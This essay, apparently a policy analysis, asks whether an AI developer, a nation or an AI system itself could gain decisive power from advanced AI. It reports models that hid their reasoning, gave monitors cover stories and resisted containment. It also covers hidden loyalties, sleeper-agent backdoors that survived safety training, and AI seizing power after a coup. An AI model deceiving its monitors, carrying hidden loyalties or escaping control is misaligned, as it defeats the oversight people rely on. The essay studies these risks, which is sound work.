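A much milder kind of dependence already exists. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began offering their strongest cybersecurity models only to approved users. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) describes how this lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. A bank without access might be easier to attack than one with it. The companies have a good reason to restrict access, since the same models can help attackers, but doing so still gives them a say in other people's security that they didn't have a few years ago.

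### Models that stay inside the company

In Cotra's other route, the company keeps its best AI to itself and uses it to develop advanced weapons, so it doesn't need government customers. Outsiders would have no comparable AI to defend themselves with.

Companies already use models they don't sell. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed one it called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic's staff used the model heavily for coding, agentic tasks and generating data, and found it noticeably better at much of this work. The improvement was smaller than that between two earlier Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos. Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release.

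By November the gap between internal and public models seems to have been much wider. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They told Mills that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe anyone can release them safely. Staff are discussing whether to reserve future models for internal use, or even whether to train new ones.

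The employees in this account want to hold the models back because the models are dangerous, not to gain power. But withholding a model for safety leaves the company with a capability that nobody else has, just as hoarding it would. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

The account also gives a strong reason to doubt that the company would hold the advantage. Mills's sources said that the new models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave human monitors a cover story. Keeping such a model in-house could increase the chance that the AI itself would gain the advantage, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice.

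A company that sells nothing needs another source of money. CNAS suggests that a developer whose AI was very good at picking stocks might earn more by trading on its advice than by selling access to it. (The Chinese developer DeepSeek began as a side project of a firm that used AI for trading.) A company with large bills for computing power would probably find it easier to keep its best model for internal use and sell access to its second best. Its customers would then be funding research that increased the company's lead over them.

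Such a company would still need to turn its research into weapons. Testing and manufacture are harder to hide than a model, and a government that found out could intervene. Cotra says this route depends on how suddenly AI improves. If the company needed several years, the government would have many chances to stop it, but if it needed only weeks, officials might not understand in time what was happening.

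### Leaders who turn AI against their own government

If a company's leaders could gain control of an existing army, they wouldn't need to build one. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI much more capable than today's could let a few people, or even one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy.

Like Stead and Hobbs, they expect that leaders could use loyal AI systems to replace people who might refuse their orders. Heads of state are the more obvious danger because they already command armed forces, but a chief executive could likewise replace employees who might object or tell the public.

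Some researchers think the greatest risk of secret loyalties comes from company leaders. An AI system might appear to serve the law and its users while covertly working for the person who had it built. If governments and armed forces later adopted such systems, the systems would still be working for that person. Company leaders could also gain exclusive access to AI that is better than any human expert at strategy, persuasion and weapons design, and use it against opponents who have nothing similar.

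The danger of a secret loyalty depends largely on whether other people could detect it. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, but 80,000 Hours describes these as very basic and easy to find. Auditors could test a suspicious model in a huge range of situations and search its training data. They would be much less likely to detect a secret loyalty if the company limited their access, or if its AI were far better than any they could use to examine it. The danger is therefore greatest when one company has a large lead, although Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think it remains serious even when several companies are equally advanced.

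A successful coup would give the company's leaders control of one state. To gain a decisive advantage, they would also need that state to dominate all the others, so this route also depends on the argument about nations. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think a coup could lead to such dominance, because very rapid AI progress might already have put the country well ahead of the rest of the world.

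Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also consider the possibility that the AI helping leaders stage a coup is secretly misaligned. The coup might succeed for a while, but the AI would then seize power from the leaders. Anyone who suspected this beforehand would have a selfish reason not to attempt a coup.

### Who counts as the developer

A company that might rule the world consists of people who can disagree, and its chief executive, board, shareholders and staff may all believe that they have the final say. Anthropic is an unusually clear example, because its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, describes how votes are divided among several groups. Anthropic has since gone public.

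| Group | Formal power in the October filing |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| The seven co-founders together | 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else |
| Holders of ordinary public shares | At most 49.9% of that vote between them |
| Other employees | A vote on certain limited matters |
| Partners such as Amazon and Google | No vote on their special shares, except where the law requires one |

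The trust has five seats, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that one seat was empty and that the other trustees included Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The founders hold their 50.1% through a single share, which a jointly owned company votes on their behalf. If most of them can't agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. Four founders who agree can therefore outvote all the public shareholders combined. The special share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the joint company for 90 days.

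The founders' share of the vote is much larger than their share of the company. By Lichtenberg's figures, the seven founders own roughly a tenth of Anthropic and hold 50.1% of the vote. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave them together with about 2% of the company and the same voting share.

Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust, although on paper it looks like the strongest of these groups because a board majority can normally replace the chief executive. He expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over afterwards. He also considers the trust better suited to governing a company than to judging the safety of AI.

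Formal votes may count for less in an emergency. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but the company couldn't function without its employees. That would no longer be true of a company whose AI did most of the work. A chief executive whom the AI obeyed might then be able to ignore the staff, and perhaps the board too.

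A decisive advantage would therefore go to whoever the AI obeyed when the company's leaders disagreed, regardless of who owned the shares. This might be the board, if the AI followed the company's legal procedures, or a few engineers, if they could change its instructions before anyone else noticed. A forecast that "Anthropic" or "OpenAI" will dominate the world doesn't identify which of these people would hold that power.

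### Cotra's two remedies

Cotra is interested in two rules that could prevent a company from gaining this kind of power. One would require AI companies to let anyone buy access to any model they use internally. The other would require them to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, and to have internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train a model to do otherwise.

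The first rule would stop a company from getting far ahead of its customers in private. Korinek and Vipra similarly suggest, for economic reasons, that outsiders should get swift access to the leading companies' most intelligent tools. But the rule would force a company with a dangerous model either to sell it or to stop using it. In November 2026, companies would have had to sell models that many of their own employees considered too unsafe to release, or give up whatever those models were adding to research, including safety research. A company might also evade the rule by setting a price that nobody could pay.

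Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend a narrower kind of sharing, in which several independent groups get access to the best AI. This would reduce the risk of misuse, though somebody would have to choose the groups. Wider access also does little to reduce dependence on a single supplier, and could increase it if everyone bought from the company with the best model. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore also want governments to buy military AI from more than one company.

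A model that put the law above its developer's orders would be useful against both of Cotra's routes, because it would refuse to help the developer's managers seize power. But the law has gaps. In a scenario from Forethought, managers at an AI company reject extra ethical limits because they would harm productivity, and the resulting AI follows any instruction that isn't illegal. Some of those instructions later help make a coup possible. Governments also write and enforce the laws, and 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it easier for officials to seize power themselves.

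Both rules would need an independent body to check that companies complied. Its inspectors would have to see secret models and training methods, which would be extremely valuable to a competitor or a foreign spy. They might also need AI nearly as good as the company's own to detect a hidden loyalty.

Governments could instead try to keep several companies at the same level, so that none became indispensable. Cotra thinks this would be difficult to arrange and would leave companies less time to make their AI safe. CNAS cites estimates that safeguards use 5% to 16% of the computing power needed to run leading models, and a company in a close race could be tempted to save money by cutting them. Policies that prevent any one company from getting too powerful could therefore make an AI system more likely to escape everyone's control.

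## The nation as the holder

A state already has an army, but so do its rivals, and nine countries have nuclear weapons. To achieve hegemony, meaning dominance over all other states, a country would need a way to counter nuclear retaliation, or an economy so large that no other country could compete. Most people who expect AI to produce a hegemon are thinking of a military victory, or at least the ability to win one.

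### The case for hegemony

Aschenbrenner expects the advantage to come from very fast military research. Situational Awareness compares it to going through the twentieth century's military inventions in less than a decade. An army that started with horses and rifles would have tanks within a couple of years, supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and then stealth aircraft. At that pace, a rival four years behind would be as outmatched as the cavalry of 1910 against the jets of 1950.

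The leader would have more weapons as well as better ones. Aschenbrenner thinks that once AI had automated physical work, the economy might grow by tens of percent a year, and robot factories could produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He thinks a lead of one to three years could be decisive. If progress were fast enough, a few months might be enough, because the first superhuman systems could perhaps shut down an older military by hacking alone.

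He doesn't take an American victory for granted. In the decade before he wrote, China added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total, so it might build the largest data centres faster. It could also steal the algorithms it lacked.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, largely accept that superintelligence could bring this much power. They write that a country that alone possessed it might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors to the Aztecs". They distinguish this strategic monopoly from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can overpower its rivals with everything short of nuclear weapons. The latter is not a decisive advantage, because the rivals could still retaliate. Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to win the race, but Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that other states would let anyone finish it.

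In both arguments, the state is a single actor that can use its country's best AI. This assumes that the government controls the AI that the country's companies build.

### Defeating nuclear retaliation

Nuclear powers try to make sure no surprise attack could destroy all their weapons. They put some missiles on trucks or trains that keep moving, and others on submarines that stay hidden for months. To prevent retaliation, an attacker has to find and destroy these missiles, intercept them after launch, or block the launch order.

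*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper in game theory, derives a condition for when a first strike would pay. Suppose winning is worth V to the attacker, retaliation would cost it D, and the strike has a probability π of disarming the victim completely. Leaving out the cost of preparing the attack, the attacker breaks even when

V = D × (1 − π) ÷ π

To justify an attempt with an even chance of success, the benefit of victory would have to be at least as great as the harm of a nuclear war. If the chance of success were 90%, a benefit one-ninth as great as that harm would be enough.

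Submarines make a high probability of success hard to reach. Suppose the victim has four at sea, and the attacker has a 90% chance of finding and sinking each one, independently of the others. The chance of sinking all four is 0.9⁴, or 66%, so to justify the attack, the gain from victory would have to be about half as large as the harm from a nuclear war. If the chance for each submarine rises to 99%, the chance of sinking all four rises to 96%, which still leaves the attacker a 4% risk of losing its largest cities.

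The best-known worry is that AI will make the oceans transparent. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), illustrates this with a hypothetical tenfold speed-up in research on undersea sensing, starting in 2030. By 2040 the field would have made progress that would have taken a century at the old pace. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles until late in this century. Before the last of them made its first patrol, sensing technology would be fifty years ahead of the level previously expected at the end of the submarines' service.

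The example has some basis in real research. A submarine's metal hull slightly disturbs the earth's magnetic field, and detectors made from superconductors are extremely sensitive to this. They must be kept very cold, which makes them awkward to use at sea. If AI helped chemists find superconductors that work at higher temperatures, a navy might be able to spread many detectors across an ocean. When the paper appeared in February 2026, AI was showing promise in this search, but nobody had confirmed a breakthrough. The navy would also have to test, manufacture and install the detectors, and faster thinking helps less with those steps.

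Defence planners have reason to worry even if the speed-up is less than tenfold. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory point out that the first Columbia-class submarine will take about eleven years to build and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. A rival with much faster research could find a weakness and exploit it before the owner had finished fixing it. To guard against this, they favour having many different means of retaliation, including some that the United States developed but never deployed, so that no single discovery could defeat them all. They acknowledge that this could start an arms race. Any country that feared another's hegemony, including China, could also adopt this strategy.

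AI can also help hide submarines. According to an analysis from the Modern War Institute at West Point, AI might detect a submarine from its wake or from tiny changes in water temperature, but the submarine's owner could use AI to insert fake images into satellite feeds, or send out underwater drones that imitate the submarine. The analysis therefore predicts a faster version of the old contest between hiders and finders, in which any lead may be short and hard to measure.

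This assumes that the hider's AI isn't too far behind the attacker's, since a decoy designed by weak AI may not fool a much stronger one. Still, the hider has the easier job, because one surviving submarine is enough for retaliation, whereas the attacker has to find them all and be confident that it has.

Missile defence has a similar problem. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when defenders reportedly intercepted 99% of 300 missiles. That rate is a great success against conventional warheads, but it lets about three missiles through, which would be catastrophic if they were nuclear. He expects robot factories to make thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. If each interceptor had an independent chance of hitting, almost nothing would get through, but a decoy that fooled one would probably fool the others. Interceptors also would not stop a weapon that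 arrives by another route, such as Poseidon, the nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia is developing.

An attacker could also try to cut a country's leaders off from their nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner imagines mouse-sized drones that infiltrate a country, sabotage its nuclear forces and kill the people in charge of them. But some states have prepared for losing their leaders. Russia reportedly still has a Soviet system called Perimeter, which passes launch authority to lower ranks if an attack kills the leaders or cuts them off. In 2022 North Korea announced that it would launch "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Such arrangements make an accidental war more likely, but they also make killing the leadership much less attractive.

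In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei isn't sure that nuclear weapons can protect a country from one with vastly better AI. Powerful AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. Or a country might take over others using only surveillance and propaganda, in which case there might never be a clear moment when the victims could see what was happening and a nuclear response would make sense. Amodei allows that none of this may be feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

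This is sensible advice for a defender, since a government should worry about even a 5% chance that its deterrent will fail. But an aggressor needs to be nearly certain that the deterrent will fail before it attacks. Amodei's doubts are therefore a good reason for precautions but a weak reason to expect hegemony. Propaganda is the exception, since it might avoid retaliation altogether. But it would have to work on the leaders and officers of a hostile state, who would be expecting it, and authoritarian states already control much of what their citizens see.

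*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. The paper adds that unjustified fear of a first strike could still make states quick to shoot in a crisis. AI is also much harder to count than missiles, so two countries could both expect to win the same war, especially if one had secretly compromised the other's computers. A state could start a nuclear war because it wrongly believed it had a decisive advantage.

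### Sabotage before the lead becomes decisive

A rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have a strong reason to act before that happened. Hendrycks and colleagues build their strategy, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), around this incentive. The name comes from the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. Since every state knows this, none should try. Rivals could begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.

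The threat is plausible because sabotage is much easier than building advanced AI. Even with worse AI, a saboteur only needs to break something the leader depends on, such as a power supply or a cooling system. At ten times the original pace of progress, an attack that delayed the leader by two months would cut a three-month lead to one month and reduce its capability advantage to a tenth of what it was. Moving the data centres underground would protect them from missiles, but not from hackers or disloyal staff, and rivals could attack before construction was finished.

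Whether a state would take this step depends partly on how suddenly it expects AI's benefits to arrive. Pruet and colleagues compare two cases. If the benefits come gradually, the country that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting. If they come abruptly, it may prefer a dangerous attack now to permanent weakness later. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models an extreme version of the abrupt case, a race in which whoever comes second is left with almost nothing. Waiting keeps both sides alive in a nuclear standoff, whereas it provides no safety in this race. But this assumes that the loser's nuclear weapons have stopped mattering, which a hegemon would first have to bring about.

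China could also attack the supply of chips. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips, if it believed American companies were close to AI that could match people at nearly everything. If the American lead grew large enough to reassure Washington, Beijing could conclude that this was its last chance to act.

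Critics doubt that threats of sabotage would keep the peace. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that nobody has defined which AI projects would justify an attack, that rivals couldn't tell whether a project had crossed such a limit, and that sabotage may not delay a project enough for the threat to be credible. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* expands on the monitoring objection. A rival can count chips and data centres, but satellites may not detect a better algorithm.

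Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that neither the American nor the Chinese government had any significant idea of what DeepSeek had invented until its model became famous in January 2025. If China's government could miss a breakthrough by a Chinese company, it's hard to be confident that a foreign government would notice the start of recursive self-improvement in time. A government that can't tell whether it has started might also attack a harmless project. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney fear confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban Missile Crisis, partly because the rules of engagement are far less clear.

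Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would do nothing while a rival made its lead in AI insurmountable. They argue that the impulse to sabotage will exist whether or not anyone adopts their strategy, so they want governments to make the situation more stable. Their proposals include better communication and verification, and building data centres far from cities so that an attack needn't kill many civilians.

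The critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) make the stronger argument about stability, but Hendrycks and Khoja are right that unstable threats can still lead to attacks. A nation seeking dominance therefore has to plan for sabotage, even if MAIM would be a poor way to prevent war.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might become dominant without attacking anyone. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), a tentative essay by Tom Davidson, examines whether the country leading in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output.

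Consider a country with 25% of world output, about the share of the United States. For every dollar it produces, the rest of the world produces three. Suppose AI lets it grow by 20% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. Its output relative to everyone else's then rises each year by a factor of

1.20 ÷ 1.03 = 1.165

To reach half of world output, the ratio has to triple, which takes about 7 years. To reach 90%, the country has to produce nine dollars for every one produced elsewhere, so the ratio has to rise 27-fold, which takes about 22 years.

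| Leader's growth | Growth elsewhere | Years to 50% of world output | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 7 | 22 |
| 10% | 3% | 17 | 50 |
| 20% | 15% | 26 | 77 |

Amodei thinks sustained growth of 10% to 20% a year may be possible, so the first two rows cover his range. The third row shows what happens if other countries also get most of the benefit. The example depends heavily on nobody being able to copy or buy the technology. If the rest of the world obtained it after three years and then also grew by 20% a year, the leader's share would rise from 25% to about 35% and stay there.

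In Davidson's own argument, the growth rate rises instead of staying constant. Today, a richer country can't quickly produce more workers. With advanced AI and robots, it could spend its output on more labour, which would produce more output. In the equation behind his charts, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so the largest economy grows fastest and its lead keeps widening.

However, if other countries trade freely with one another, they grow like one large economy, and a bloc with 75% of world output would grow three times as fast as a country with 25%. This is why a country would need to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share through its lead in AI, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The United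 States and its allies together already have more than half.

No country makes everything it needs, and the chip industry alone depends on suppliers in many countries. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. That would be a terrible depression by today's standards, but an economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, and a government set on dominance might accept the temporary loss.

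Davidson finds it harder to answer the objection that technology spreads. AI can do mental work, but most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside any one country. An American AI company could earn a lot by helping a German manufacturer build advanced robots, and the robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop American companies from making very profitable sales to friendly countries. Davidson thinks it might do so if a small group had seized power, or if the democracies jointly shut out authoritarian states, as they have begun to do with chips.

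In a comment on the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks would mostly stop once AIs did all the research. On this view, even a small country with a long enough head start could outgrow everyone else, provided the others didn't attack it or impose a very strict embargo. This is a fair answer to the worry about theft, but it doesn't address the case of the German factory, which bought its technology.

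A country might make a temporary lead permanent by expanding into space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that claimed most of the solar system's resources while it was ahead would stay ahead after others caught up technologically. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources, particularly if other countries saw what it was doing.

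Even producing 90% of world output would not by itself give a country a decisive advantage. The countries producing the other 10% could include several nuclear powers, which would have had years to notice that they were becoming irrelevant. Davidson sets aside the possibility that they would use force to prevent this. A country that rich could afford extensive missile defence, so its wealth would make a military advantage easier to gain, but it would still need one.

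### Whether the best AI is enough

Both routes depend on better AI giving a country a large advantage over rivals whose AI is nearly as good. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question this by imagining AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country at level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15, but it wouldn't necessarily defeat one at level 29. If no single step is decisive, the winner has to get many steps ahead while its rivals are trying to steal its models or sabotage its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate the security of AI companies at two or three on a five-level scale, where only the top level would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state.

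Aschenbrenner could answer that a rival a few months behind would be many levels behind if progress were fast enough, and the arithmetic of a three-month lead supports this. The objection still partly holds, because a country could reach superintelligence first and still find its rival too strong to conquer.

Another objection is that inventing a technology matters less than putting it to use. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that technologies with many applications, such as electricity, take decades to spread through an economy, and that the countries which absorb them best gain the most. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite earlier work by Ding and Allan Dafoe, which drew on the history of such technologies and found it rather unlikely that states could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. Military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most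 important weapons, which must first be built.

Advanced AI might be different because it could help with its own adoption, perhaps by redesigning a factory to make better use of it, which electricity couldn't do. Legal and military procedures may still hold back adoption. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared a military that can't absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

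Graylin, a technology executive who worked in China for decades, says that certifying an AI model for secret American military work can take more than 12 months, and that planners of recent operations against Iran reportedly used a model that was 20 months old. Graylin estimates that the American lead over China has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. If those figures are right, the delay in adopting the model was about seven to ten times as long as the lead. In an emergency, a government would presumably skip some of the certification process, but it would then be trusting its defence to a system it had barely tested.

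Bauschard questions what it means for a country to lead in AI, since one country might have the best model while another has more robots, better cyber defences or a military that uses AI more competently. An AI-driven drone still needs minerals, factories, energy and people to move it to the battlefield. By Graylin's figures, China accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots and adds more generating capacity each year than all other countries combined. The United States is stronger in computing, with more than ten times as many data centres as China by the estimates Bauschard cites.

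The factories a country already has would matter at the start of an industrial explosion, though people who expect a very rapid one think superintelligence would soon make up for a shortage. If robot factories doubled in number every year, a country that began with four times as many as its rival would be two years ahead, which could outweigh the rival's lead of several months in AI.

Allies matter for similar reasons. The United States needs chips from Taiwan and the machines that make them from the Netherlands, and it produces more than half of world output only together with its allies. A coalition might therefore hold the advantage, and its members would have to agree on how to use it. They might also worry that the strongest member would eventually leave them behind too.

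A country can also lose its advantage through its own accidents. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) borrows Ding's distinction between a sprint to advanced AI and the marathon of using it. Jackson expects damaging failures to be a normal part of that marathon. A country's advantage then depends on the benefit that remains after subtracting the damage, and a country that manages failures well could overtake one that started earlier.

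Suppose the leader gains 100 units a year from AI but loses 40 to accidents and misuse. A more careful rival starts two years later, gains 80 a year and loses 10. The leader nets 60 a year and the rival 70. Fourteen years after the leader starts, their net totals are equal, and from then on the rival is ahead.

Fourteen years is a long time if, as Aschenbrenner expects, a lead of a few years settles the race. If the leader could disarm its rival in the third year, a better safety record wouldn't save the rival. Resilience matters most if AI's benefits are large but gradual, and in that case a decisive advantage is unlikely anyway. Resilience could still matter in a fast race if an accident were serious enough, for example if an AI system disabled its own country's air defences during a crisis.

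## Who can command or overrule whom: AI, developer and government

Private companies train the leading AI systems, so a government can gain a decisive advantage from AI only if it controls the developer and the developer controls the AI.

A government can command an AI through its developer only if the AI obeys the developer and the government controls the developer. If the AI has stopped obeying, officials who seize the developer get its offices and staff but still can't direct the AI, so neither the developer nor the state gains the advantage. If the AI obeys the developer but the government can't control the developer, the developer keeps the advantage.

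### The chances for each holder

Let a be the chance that the developer controls the AI, and s the chance that the state controls the developer. Let d be the chance that a given holder can convert superior AI into decisive power. Then:

AI system's chance = (1 − a) × d(AI)

developer's chance = a × (1 − s) × d(developer)

state's chance = a × s × d(state)

Suppose that a is 0.6, s is 0.8, and an uncontrolled AI would have a 50% chance of converting its abilities into decisive power, compared with 20% for a developer and 40% for a state.

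| Holder | Calculation | Result | Result if d is 0.4 for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 0.4 × 0.5 | 20% | 16% |
| Developer | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| State | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.4 | 19% | 19% |
| Nobody | The remainder | 58% | 60% |

The inputs are invented, and readers can substitute their own. Someone who equates intelligence with power would use the same d for all three holders, as in the last column. This doubles the developer's chance, because it assumes a company is as able as a state to overpower other states. It also puts the state ahead of the AI system, although the assumptions about control are unchanged.

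Better methods for controlling AI raise both the developer's and the state's chances of holding the advantage. If a rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the AI system's chance falls from 20% to 5%, while the developer's rises to 3.6% and the state's to 29%. Greater state control over companies makes the state more likely and the developer less likely to hold the advantage, without changing the AI system's chance.

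In practice, one link can weaken the other. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on AI alignment for national security, quotes the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Suppose the government gains more control over developers, raising s to 0.95, but hurries them so much that a falls to 0.5. The state's chance stays at 19%, while the AI system's rises to 25%.

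A government may not know that the developer has lost control. CNAS describes how Anthropic's researchers trained "sleeper agent" models to behave normally until a trigger appeared. The models passed standard safety tests, and further safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. A military that bought such a model might discover this behaviour during a war, when the model encountered untested conditions.

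The calculation leaves out joint holders, such as a president and a company's leaders acting together. It also treats state control as a single thing, which is hard to defend after the events of 2026.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the company gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the mass surveillance AI would make possible.

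On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its affiliates, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Treating the company as too dangerous to use is hard to reconcile with treating it as indispensable.

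Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. She struck down one of the designations and blocked the government-wide ban. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

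On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

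Anthropic puts the cost of the government's punishment at billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Neither the threats nor the punishment made the company accept the contract term, but it could not stop the Pentagon from buying AI elsewhere. At the February meeting, Hegseth said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" his department.

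For the copies of Claude that the military already had, the government hardly needed to control Anthropic. The restrictions existed only in the contract, and Judge Lin found that Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically, couldn't see directly how the Pentagon used the model, and had no access to it once it ran on national-security systems.

The appeals court was more worried about later versions of Claude. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about using Claude in a sensitive military operation abroad, and a Pentagon official feared that the company might make its software stop working, though Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the judges reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on models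 "trapped in amber". Anthropic could therefore overrule the military through training, without secret access.

This matters more when AI improves quickly. If progress were ten times as fast as in the worked example of a three-month lead, a government that kept its copy but lost the company's cooperation would be behind by a factor of 32 after three months. To avoid that, it would have to keep the developer working for it, or get the staff, chips and research methods to continue the work itself.

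The judges also conflated the government's control over the developer with the developer's control over its AI. At a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas said that Anthropic's model was still unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box." This unpredictability is a reason to doubt that any developer fully controls its AI. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models. Replacing Anthropic with a more obedient company would give the Pentagon more control over its supplier, but the new supplier's AI might be just as unpredictable.

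Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the government, not the supplier, should control lawful uses of critical military AI, though a company may still criticise the government or decline its business. The practical concern is reasonable, because a commander can't plan an operation around software that might refuse a task. However, the Pentagon could have addressed this by buying from another supplier, which Judge Lin agreed it was free to do.

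Punishing Anthropic also puts pressure on its competitors. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. If she's right, the government may have gained more control over the industry than its failure to change Anthropic's position suggests.

### The power to stop and the power to direct

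The government had much less trouble taking models off the market. On June 12, 2026, it suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company disabled both models for all customers. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing the security concerns. Anthropic began restoring access on July 1.

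The Pentagon had tried for months to get one contract term and failed, while a single directive removed two of the world's strongest models from sale during a commercial race. But the directive was about foreign nationals, so Anthropic's American employees could presumably have kept using the models internally. It would have done little to stop a company from keeping its best AI for its own research.

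An executive order in the same month called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order says this is not a licensing requirement, but OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, calls the result a licensing system in practice. After what happened to Fable and Mythos, a company had good reason to volunteer. However, because the framework is tied to a release date, it does not clearly apply to a model that its developer never releases.

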